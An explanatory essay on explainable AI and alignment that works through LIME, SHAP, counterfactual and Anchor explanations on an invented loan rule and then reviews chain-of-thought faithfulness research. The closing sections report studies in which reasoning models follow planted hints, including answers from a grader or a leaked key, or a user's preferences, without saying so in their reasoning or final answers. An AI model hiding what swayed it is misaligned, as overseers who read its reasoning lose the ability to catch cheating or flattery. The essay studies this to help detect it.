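# Explainable AI as a means of alignment: how much explanation, and for whom

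## What explanation is meant to contribute to alignment

Explainable AI is the set of methods that give people an account, called an explanation, of why an AI system produced an output or behaves as it does. Machine learning created much of the need for explanations. When a programmer writes a decision rule by hand, anyone who reads the code can find it. A machine-learning model usually has no such rule. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a body of data. A large neural network has billions of parameters, which individually mean nothing to a reader. Engineers call such a model opaque, or a black box.

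AI alignment is the task of making AI systems act in line with what people want and value. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) analyses 172 papers and finds that definitions of alignment vary widely and often lack depth. It defines alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous systems that puts abstract values into practice in particular settings and balances the conflicting demands of different groups. It also notes that it is hard to determine how values influence a system when the system is opaque.

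The usual test of a model scores its predictions against the correct answers. If that score captured everything people cared about, few would need an explanation. Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people ask for one when the formal training objective does not match the real costs of using the model. For example, an employer wants a hiring algorithm to be productive, ethical and legal, but can rarely write ethics or legality into the training objective.

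Lipton's clearest case is a model, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the records was real. Patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment and so had died less often. More records of the same kind would have shown the same pattern. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given asthmatic patients less of the care that had lowered their death rate.

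### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation because it is simple enough for a trained person to follow its computation. In Lipton's strictest version of this test, a person must be able to work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. No family of models passes automatically. A decision tree with thousands of branches can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a short formula can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity as inputs.

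The alternative is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact for a model that people cannot read directly. It may be a feature attribution, which assigns a number to each input's contribution to the output, or a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. It may also be a set of similar past cases or a sentence in plain language. Developers keep the opaque model's accuracy, but the explanation is separate from the model's computation and may not match it.

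Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single output, such as why the model refused a particular loan, while a global explanation covers which inputs the model depends on across all applicants and where it tends to fail. A local explanation is a poor guide to other cases. Lipton points out that a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence the output, can change greatly when a single pixel moves.

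Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes, and plausibility is the degree to which it seems right to a person. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions and a second model, trained on human players' explanations, put the strategy into words. The second model's explanations will sound like those of a sensible player, but its training does not reward it for matching how the first model chose its actions. Readers can judge plausibility from the explanation alone, but checking faithfulness requires tests on the model, such as changing the input that supposedly mattered and watching the output. Lipton worried that developers who tune explanations to satisfy their readers may, deliberately or not, produce misleading but plausible ones.

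### The DARPA programme and early practice

Some expert systems of the 1970s could explain themselves in a limited way. MYCIN, a research prototype that diagnosed blood infections from hand-written rules, could list the rules behind a diagnosis. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha judged that such systems did not meet users' needs, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not enough to explain it. They also judged that the systems failed too easily in real conditions. Later learned models performed far better but were opaque.

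DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched its four-year Explainable AI (XAI) programme in May 2017. Eleven teams developed methods and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The agency envisaged three strategies: altering neural networks so that they learn more explainable features, building interpretable models, and experimenting on a black-box model to infer a simpler one that approximates it. All three were based on the belief that the most accurate methods are the least explainable. Gunning and Aha illustrated this trade-off with a graph that they labelled notional.

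The programme's explanations were meant for end users, the people who depend on a system's recommendations or actions. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed what such a user would ask: why the system did this, why not something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. Only the first two questions concern a single output, and answering those about success, failure and trust requires knowledge of the system as a whole.

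Gunning's slides also describe how explanation should help. It revises the user's mental picture of the system, which replaces initial trust or mistrust with appropriate trust and so makes appropriate use possible. Trust, reliance and trustworthiness are distinct. Trust is an attitude, reliance is the act of following the system's advice, and trustworthiness is how far people can reasonably trust the system's outputs. A doctor may distrust a system and follow it anyway because the ward is full. A well-written explanation may raise trust in a bad system without improving the system. For alignment, the goal is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance.

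Organisations put the methods to a different use. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explainability tools; the rest described how their organisations had used them. Most deployments served the organisation's own machine-learning engineers, who used explanations to debug models and check them before release. Domain experts, such as loan officers and content moderators, were the next most common users. No interviewee reported deploying a global technique, so the DARPA user's questions about when a system fails went largely unanswered.

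The interviewees had reasons for not sharing explanations outside their organizations. Explanations often reflected accidental correlations, so an expert had to vet them first. Some took too long to compute, and some risked leaking private data. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium. The calculation was too slow, and it mostly picked out outliers who influenced everybody's premium rather than customers similar to the driver who was asking.

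The study predates today's language models. Most of the organisations in its second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies good practice, so they probably paid more attention to the subject than most. Later research also focused on engineers. *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023) drew on 36 interviews, mainly about industrial automation and autonomous vehicles. Nineteen were with data scientists, who usually have to give support at every stage of a model's life. Two were with safety engineers and two with certification and standardisation engineers.

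### Four routes from explanation to alignment

An explanation contributes to alignment only if someone uses it. A developer may use it to find and fix a fault, a user to rely on the system only when it is right, an affected person to contest a decision, and an assessor or regulator to gain evidence. Each of these uses works only if the explanation is faithful, the reader understands it, the reader can act on it, and the action changes the system or the decision. If each of these four conditions held independently in nine cases out of ten, all four would hold in only about two out of three.

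Explanation can contribute to alignment most directly through developers, because they can change the model themselves. The data scientists whom Bhatt and colleagues interviewed wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs, which inputs they could drop, and whether drift in the data after release affected the most important inputs. In the pneumonia case, the explanation has to show correctly that asthma lowers the predicted risk; an unfaithful one would lead the developer to repair something harmless. The developer then has to know enough medicine, or ask someone who does, to see that a true pattern in the records is a fault in a tool for allocating care. The repair also has to last, and merely deleting the asthma input may not be enough, because the retrained model could recover the same pattern from inhaler prescriptions.

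This approach is also hard to scale. One company in the same study analysed drivers' facial expressions on video. Its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people who smile also raise their cheeks. Heat maps of influential regions helped its engineers with single videos but not with 100 million frames, because averaging pixel scores over many images gives a meaningless result.

A user needs an explanation that helps them decide whether to trust the system in a particular case. Gunning and Aha's example is an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from an algorithm that raises many false alarms. Even a faithful and readable explanation helps the analyst catch errors only if explanations of wrong recommendations look different from explanations of right ones, and noticing the difference usually requires knowing something that the system has missed. Lipton makes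 the related point that people lose nothing by handing control to a model that errs only where they would err too, but that supervision remains valuable if the model errs on cases that people find easy. The analyst also needs the time and authority to overrule the system. Overruling it corrects one decision but does not change the model, which can make the same error for the next analyst.

People affected by a decision usually control neither the model nor the decision. Lipton set two requirements for an explanation that would help them contest it: clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims, and a natural way to dispute those claims and have the decision changed if they are false. One firm that Bhatt and colleagues describe produced attributions like "55% of the decision was decided by your age". An applicant can understand this but can do little with it, except perhaps complain that age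 should not count. If the lender instead says that $5,000 more in income would have secured the loan, an applicant whose income the lender recorded wrongly can point to the error. This supports contestability, the ability to have a wrong decision reviewed and reversed. An applicant whose income is correct has a target for next time, which is called recourse. Contestability depends on a reviewer with the power to reverse the decision, and recourse depends on the lender still using a similar model when the applicant returns.

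An assessor needs evidence about a system's whole range of use, so a few well-explained cases are not enough. Banks were early to gather such evidence because US supervisory guidance on model risk already required them to examine whether a model was conceptually sound, monitor it and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. At financial institutions in the study by Bhatt and colleagues, risk analysts reviewed feature attributions before launch to check that the model used the same inputs a person would use for the same task. The assessor must also be able to withhold approval or demand changes, or the evidence has no effect. This also applies to a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

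Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally treated the judgement of domain experts as the ground truth for explanations. This weakens the risk analysts' check, because an expert who disagrees with an explanation cannot tell from it alone whether the model is wrong or the explanation misrepresents a sound model. If the expert agrees, a bad model with a plausible explanation passes. Expert agreement therefore shows only that an explanation is plausible, but the assessor needs to know whether it is faithful to the model, especially when the company seeking approval also supplies the explanation.

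### Amount and audience

How much to explain and whom to explain it to are separate questions, but the answer to each constrains the other because readers differ in what they know and can do. A developer could give the same twenty reasons to an applicant, an engineer or an auditor, or give any of them just one. An engineer looking for a fault may want to see every input and how the inputs interact. An applicant can act on a single reason, such as a wrong entry that they can correct. Publishing the code would disclose the most, but as Bhatt and colleagues observe, most users would not find an intelligible explanation in it.

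It therefore makes sense to identify the audience first. Partnership on AI's *Explainable AI in Practice Falls Short of Transparency Goals* recommends asking who the explanation is for, what those people need to know, and why. Bhatt and colleagues add that developers should ask these people directly and find out how they will use the explanation. They might, for instance, check a model once or send back corrections that change it.

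The right amount of explanation also depends on what the reader could do with the extra detail. In Lipton's example, FICO trained its credit models with logistic regression, a comparatively simple method, and cited interpretability as a reason. Applicants who know that the score depends on their ratio of debt to available credit can raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits, with no change in their ability to repay. If enough of them do this, the score becomes less predictive. An auditor can receive the same detail without this effect.

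## How a single decision is explained, and how faithful the account is

Post hoc methods can give different accounts of the same decision even when each has worked correctly. An invented loan rule, small enough to check by hand, shows why. It has three inputs, income, debt and payment record, each worth 1 if good and 0 if bad. (For debt, good means low.)

score = 40·income + 20·debt + 20·record + 20·debt·record

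The lender approves every application that scores at least 60. The last term is an interaction, which adds its 20 points only if debt and record are both good. One applicant with good income, bad debt and a bad record scores 40, so the lender refuses her the loan. The table lists all eight possible applicants, with her case in bold. The last column comes from a simplified model of the rule, explained below.

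| Income | Debt | Record | Score | Decision | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse | −5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 | refuse | 25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 | refuse | 25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 60 | approve | 55 |
| **1** | **0** | **0** | **40** | **refuse** | **35** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 60 | approve | 65 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 60 | approve | 65 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | approve | 95 |

Most post hoc methods give a model inputs and build an account from its outputs. Here we can check that account against the formula.

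### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour near that case. As Fleisher (2022) describes in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, LIME first makes many altered copies of the input, for example by changing the debt total or salary in a loan application, or by covering patches of a photograph with grey. It then runs the original model on every copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original input, and fits a linear model to the weighted results. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

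In symbols, LIME picks from a family of simple models the model g that minimises

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies z. The original model's output for a copy is f(z), the simple model's output is g(z), and π(z) is the copy's weight, which falls with its distance from the original input. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of inputs g uses.

The loan rule has only eight possible cases, so an analyst can fit a linear model to all of them. With equal weights and no complexity penalty, the best fit is −5 + 40·income + 30·debt + 30·record. A linear model cannot contain the interaction, so the fit adds ten points each to debt and record and lowers the constant by five. It misses every score by exactly five points and predicts 35 for the applicant instead of 40. It still gives the right decision in seven of the eight cases. The exception is an applicant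 with bad income and everything else good. The lender approves this applicant with a score of 60, but the fit gives 55, which would mean a refusal.

LIME is local because it gives more weight to copies closer to the applicant, which equal weights don't do. Suppose instead that each changed input divides a copy's weight by four. The fit becomes −0.8 + 40·income + 24·debt + 24·record and predicts 39.2 for the applicant. Copies in which debt and record are both good now carry little weight, so the interaction matters less. If the weights fall more steeply, the debt and record coefficients both approach 20. The estimated effect of good debt is therefore 30 points, 24 points or nearly 20, depending on a setting the analyst chooses.

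A model with dozens of inputs has too many possible cases to list, so LIME samples them at random, and a second run may give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* showed in 2019 that this sampling adds uncertainty that users should not overlook. Users can at least check how often the linear model agrees with the original on the sampled cases. According to Fleisher, LIME indicates when it cannot find a reasonably faithful linear model.

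### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a prediction, such as an applicant's score, they divide the difference between that score and a reference applicant's score among the model's inputs. The analyst starts with the reference applicant's values, switches them one at a time to the real applicant's, and records how much the score changes each time. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that input is switched, taken over all possible orders.

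A reference applicant with all three inputs good scores 100, and the applicant whose decision is being explained, with good income but bad debt and a bad record, scores 40. If debt switches to bad first, the score falls from 100 to 60, a change of −40. If the record has already switched, debt lowers the score from 60 to 40, a change of −20. These two situations are equally common among the possible orders, so the Shapley value of debt is the average, −30. The same reasoning gives −30 for record. Income gets 0 because both applicants have good income. The three values add up to −60, the whole gap between 100 and 40.

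For a model with d inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain j. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others keep their reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S switch before j. An exact calculation needs eight values of v for three inputs and over a billion for thirty, so software estimates the result from a sample.

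Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this idea. They proved that, within a class of additive importance measures, only one solution has a certain set of desirable properties. But the solution is unique only once the analyst has settled what v means, and v depends on the reference. The same refusal gives these Shapley values with four different references:

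| Reference | Reference score | Income | Debt | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs good | 100 | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| All inputs bad | 0 | +40 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the record bad | 60 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Average of all eight cases | 45 | +20 | −12.5 | −12.5 |

Every row is arithmetically correct, so a lender who did not want to discuss the refusal could choose the all-bad reference and truthfully report that income gave the applicant 40 points and that nothing counted against her.

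In practice, the reference is usually a dataset, which can be averaged over in two ways. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that the most widely used SHAP software takes marginal averages, which are easier to estimate. These averages combine some of the applicant's values with other people's, even if nobody has the resulting combination. Suppose debt and record are always both good or both bad in the lender's data. If a developer raises the score for good income, bad debt and a good record from 60 to 100, no real applicant's score changes, but the Shapley value against the all-good reference moves from −30 to −10 for debt and from −30 to −50 for record.

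Conditional averages avoid this problem by using only people who resemble the applicant in the inputs already switched. However, an input that the model ignores can then get credit because it is correlated with one that the model uses. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites work in which the conditional version gave large attributions to completely irrelevant inputs.

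### Counterfactual explanations and Anchors

A counterfactual explanation leaves out how many points each input contributed. Which change counts as the smallest depends on how the method measures size. If it counts the inputs changed, two changes tie for smallest in the loan applicant's case, because changing either her debt or her record to good would bring her to 60. The lender then has to decide whether to mention one or both. Paying off a debt might take her months and clearing her record years, so a method that measured size by time would favour paying off the debt.

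Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual strong if no smaller change would alter the decision, and weak if it is just a case with a different decision. Practical algorithms search near the original case, often by following the model's slope, and stop when they find a case that gets a different decision, so they produce weak counterfactuals. For the loan applicant, "good debt and a good record would have secured the loan" is true but weak, because one of those two changes would have been enough.

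Anchors, a method from 2018, explains a decision with a rule that the case satisfies and that usually leads to the same decision in other cases that satisfy it. The rule's precision is the share of cases satisfying it that get the same decision. Its coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy it. If the eight loan cases are equally common, the rule "bad debt" covers half of them and has a precision of 75 per cent, since the lender refuses three of the four. The rule "bad debt and bad record" covers only a quarter but has a precision of 100 per cent. It is a sufficient reason, because the lender refuses every applicant with both, whatever their income.

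### Correct accounts that differ

The applicant could therefore learn that her debt and her record each lowered her score by 30 points, that a good debt level adds about 24 points in cases like hers, that a good debt level alone would have secured the loan, or that the lender refuses everyone with a bad debt level and a bad record. All four statements are correct, and calculating them more accurately would not make them agree, because they differ in the comparison they make, in how far beyond her case they extend, and in whether they concern the score or the decision.

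A bigger problem is that one explanation can fit models that treat the applicant very differently. Suppose a stricter lender uses this rule:

score = 40·income + 5·debt + 5·record + 50·debt·record

The applicant again scores 40, and an applicant with all inputs good scores 100. The Shapley values against that reference are still 0, −30 and −30, and the equally weighted linear fit still has coefficients of 40, 30 and 30. But with the stricter lender, changing only her debt input to good raises her score to just 45, which is still a refusal. An applicant who reads "debt: −30" might expect to reach 70 by paying off her debt. She would reach 60 with one lender and 45 with the other, and she can't tell which from the attribution, though she could from a counterfactual explanation.

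### Checks on real models

Nobody has a readable formula for a large neural network, so researchers have to test an explanation's faithfulness indirectly. Readers' approval shows only that the explanation is plausible. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) add in *The XAI Alignment Problem* that tuning explanations for plausibility, regardless of whether the decisions are correct, leads users to trust a system too much or too little.

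One test of faithfulness is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. A saliency map that reflects what a network has learned should change in both cases. Maps based on plain gradients (the slope of the output with respect to each pixel) did change, as did maps from a method called Grad-CAM. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed much the same even when the network's upper layers were random. Such maps can look convincing because they trace the edges of objects in the picture, which are there whatever the network has learned. A map can also pass the test and still misrepresent how the network uses the image.

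Fleisher cites work by Krishna and colleagues (2022) showing that different methods often disagree. For example, LIME and SHAP may rank different inputs as the most important for the same decision. Some disagreement is harmless, as with the loan rule, because the methods measure different things. It becomes harmful when a user treats either method's list of inputs as the reasons for the decision, or when a company runs several methods and shows the most flattering result. Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that developers can deliberately build models for which LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations.

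### What attributions cannot settle

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem with the two lenders is general. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline, their term for the reference. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one and accumulates the model's slope along the way.

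The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The input in question is continuous and can vary on both sides of its actual value, and the baseline includes some values outside the small neighbourhood that interests the user. A single training example outside it can be enough.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way near the case and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe them correctly.

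Suppose a user wants to know whether the score rises or falls as income increases around the applicant's level. Specificity here is the user's lowest probability of answering correctly across all models in which the score rises, and sensitivity is the lowest across all models in which it falls. By the theorem, if the user relies only on the attribution, the two add up to at most 1. The user could do as well by tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for both.

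The reason is easiest to see in a model with a single input, where completeness means the attribution must equal the output for this case minus the average output over the baseline. If the applicant scores 50 and the average is 40, the attribution to her income is +10 whether the score is rising or falling at that income, because the model's outputs at other incomes can bring the average to 40. The full proof shows that the class contains a model with any combination of local behaviour and attribution value.

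So we cannot infer from a positive attribution that raising an input would raise the output, or from a zero attribution that the model is insensitive to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer-trial eligibility whose researchers drew the second conclusion, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that the criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival.

The theorem concerns the worst model in the class, and attributions may be more reliable for networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility with a calculation and an experiment. The calculation uses very simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. For one chosen case and a range of baselines, the attribution had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models.

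The experiment used ten neural networks trained on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test examples from each dataset, single inputs were varied by up to a tenth of their range to find the networks' true local behaviour. Attributions were then tested on whether they could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to an input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of gradients did much better on some of the tables, but on images all the methods were close to guessing. The image tests covered one pixel at a time, and few users would want to know the effect of a single pixel. The results for tables matter more for decisions like loans, and they favour methods that rely on the model's behaviour near the case being explained.

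Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users specify what they want to know and then query the model directly. The loan applicant's question can be answered with one query, by changing debt to good and running the rule again. Harder questions take more queries. For a model with ten inputs whose output changes no faster than its inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect over 90 per cent of cases in which a 5 per cent change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1 per cent, with no false alarms. In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

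*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives an impossibility result for attributions even for extremely simple functions with only one group of correlated inputs, and a positive result for methods that assign a number to a whole group. Grouping also helps with the interaction in the loan rule. Against the all-good reference, debt and record together account for −60, so the analyst does not have to decide how to split the interaction between them.

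### When an explanation carries information

Günther and colleagues take a broader approach that also covers counterfactuals and Anchors. Their starting point is what the reader already knows, which they represent as a class of functions that the model might be. The reader first keeps only the functions that give the known output for the case, and then only those that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step makes the class less complex:

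Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict)

F_predict is the set of functions that match the output, and F_explain is the subset that also match the explanation. Rₙ is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a set can fit random labels on n data points. If Rₙ is no lower for F_explain than for F_predict, the explanation has ruled out nothing substantial about how the model behaves on other inputs.

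Faithfulness alone does not make an explanation informative. "The lender refused because your score was 40" is faithful to the loan rule but adds nothing for a reader who already knows the score.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model may be | Informative if the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function whose slopes are bounded and change slowly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
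| Anchor with precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Weak counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Perfect anchor | – | even a tree of any depth |
| Strong counterfactual | – | even a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

These theorems assume continuous data, models with bounded outputs, and explanations computed exactly. Several of the positive results for trees also need a large enough n. The negative results don't depend on anyone acting in bad faith, so they apply equally to a developer debugging her own model.

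The SHAP result is the least obvious, since SHAP uses the model's behaviour far from the case. It holds because, with continuous inputs, SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one exact input value with the case. A tree of unlimited depth can fit any finite sample in regions small enough to avoid all those points. The result does not apply to perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals, because they guarantee the decision for a whole region around the case. That guarantee is hard to obtain for a large network, because testing a sample of points cannot rule out an exception between them.

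Informativeness is also a low standard. SHAP values meet it for the loan rule, which has a small, fixed set of cases. A reader who knows the applicant's score of 40 can work out from the SHAP total of −60 that an applicant with all inputs good scores 100. However, the values do not show whether good debt alone is enough. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient.

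How far the negative results apply in practice depends on how simple trained models are. Günther and colleagues note that their theory does not yet measure how much information an explanation carries, and that researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, meaning that the classifiers' slopes change slowly. A developer may therefore be able to show that a model is simple enough, or can instead guarantee that the explanation is locally stable, for example that the gradient changes only slowly within a stated distance of the case. Günther and colleagues conclude that readers can deduce nothing tangible from current local explanations without one of these. They find it hard to imagine such methods being suitable for audits or regulation.

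### Using an interpretable model instead

If a post hoc explanation is reliable only when the model is simple, a developer might as well use a model that people can read. Cynthia Rudin argued for this in 2019. As Fleisher reports her case, developers often do not have to trade accuracy for interpretability, because for many uses a decision tree or a linear regression is about as accurate as a neural network. And if a simple model used to explain a black box reproduced its output in every case, the developer could use the simple model instead, so a post hoc explanation is needed only where it is sometimes wrong.

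The usual reply to Rudin is that many tasks require opaque models. Many developers find neural networks significantly more accurate at visual recognition, translation and game playing. This is compatible with Rudin's claim, which covers many uses but not all, so developers have to decide task by task. A lender with a few dozen well-understood inputs can train both kinds of model and compare them, and should have to show a real gain in accuracy before using the opaque one. A developer of image-recognition software often has no interpretable model of similar accuracy.

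### Rationalisation or idealisation

Critics also object to post hoc explanations in principle. Babic and colleagues (2021), whom Fleisher quotes, call them "fool's gold" because the reasons they give are generated after the fact and need not be the actual reasons for a prediction or have any causal connection to it. They say people who read these explanations gain only "ersatz understanding". As Fleisher lays out the objection, the explanation model computes a different function from the black box and does not match its outputs perfectly, so it probably does not provide significant understanding.

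Fleisher accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion, because the same reasoning would discredit much of science. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No such molecules exist, yet students who learn the law still understand something about pressure and volume. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats share food. These falsehoods are idealisations that keep the model simple, show which factors make no important difference, and isolate the pattern of interest.

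Fleisher argues that LIME's inaccuracies help people understand a decision. A linear equation is simple enough to follow, setting an input's weight to zero marks it as unimportant for the case, and staying close to the case isolates the small changes that a person could actually make. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME's linear model worked nothing like the network it was explaining, but it showed that the network was relying on snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies.

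Fleisher's argument counters the claim that post hoc explanations cannot work in principle, but it does not show that any particular explanation works. Physicists rely on the ideal gas law because they know when it fails. Fleisher agrees that explanations should meet the standards of other scientific models, such as predictive success, and concedes that current methods may often fall short, given how much they disagree with one another.

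Measuring the error can show the applicant whether to count on approval. The linear fit to the original loan rule is never wrong by more than five points. It predicts 65 for her if her debt were good, so her true score would be at least 60 and the lender would approve the loan. For the stricter lender, the fit has the same coefficients, but its constant is −12.5 and it can be wrong by 12.5 points. It predicts 57.5, so her true score could be anywhere from 45 to 70 and she could not count on approval.

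## How language models are explained

Unlike a loan model that returns only a score, a language model can also write an explanation of its output. People can therefore learn about its reasoning from its written explanations or from researchers' measurements of its internal computation. Anyone can read a written explanation, but it can describe a method the model did not use. Measurements are closer to the actual computation, but they require specialists and so far capture only part of it.

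### Chain of thought and answers to "why?"

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far, calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A chain of thought is the reasoning text the model writes this way before its answer. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write long chains of thought. This method rewards a model for outputs that score well, which makes similar outputs more likely.

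A chain of thought can be part of the computation because the model takes its own earlier text as input. A model that has written "3 × 14 = 42" can use the 42 in its next step. The model's own reply to a later question such as "why did you say that?" is a post hoc explanation, because it cannot have influenced the original answer.

Only an experiment can show whether the reasoning influences the answer. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut off the reasoning of Claude models partway, inserted mistakes into it and reworded it. The reasoning's influence on the answers varied substantially from task to task, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes. If a serious mistake in one step of the reasoning does not change the answer, the model probably did not depend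 on that step.

### The hint test

Reasoning can influence an answer and still leave out something else that did. Researchers look for such omissions with a hint test:

1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

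faithfulness rate = (switched and acknowledged the hint) / (switched)

If a hint changes 30 answers out of 100 and the reasoning acknowledges it in 12 of them, the rate is 40 per cent. The other 70 questions do not count, because the hint had no visible effect on them.

Chen and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. As Young reports their results, the chains of thought mentioned the hints that had changed the model's answer only 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so length alone does not indicate faithfulness. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, their chains of thought mentioned this in under 2 per cent of cases.

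Both models are now old. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7 per cent of the cases. The rate ran from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not do consistently better. The kind of hint made a large difference:

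| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

Someone who reads these models' reasoning to catch cheating would therefore miss less than someone who reads it to catch deference to authority.

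The percentages depend heavily on how the researcher measures them. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge counted more responses as acknowledgements, and that the model may have changed. Young's main judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4. A second procedure, which searched for keywords first, raised the overall rate to 82.6 per cent and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so a few answers may have switched for reasons other than the hint. These rates are useful for comparing models within one study, but they do not measure how honest a model is in general.

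Users who see only the final answer learn much less. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. But the prompts asked only for a choice among four options, so a model could have left out the hint because it wasn't asked what influenced its choice.

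### Cues that reach a model through its tools

Language models increasingly work as agents that search files, read email and use other software. Information that sways an agent may come from any of these sources. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The researchers planted signs of a user's preferences, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative, and then asked for a view on a topic such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. The signs appeared in either the user's message or a tool's output, and they either stated the preference in a summary or left the model to infer it from emails, chat messages or browsing history.

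Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than a passing mention. The reasoning had to state a decision to fit the answer to the preference. They then calculated how often a model followed a preference without recording that decision:

unverbalised adoption = cue-following rate × (1 − verbalised commitment rate)

The verbalised commitment rate is the share of preference-following answers whose reasoning states the decision. If half of all answers follow the preference and 40 per cent of those state the decision in their reasoning, then 30 per cent of all answers follow the preference without stating the decision.

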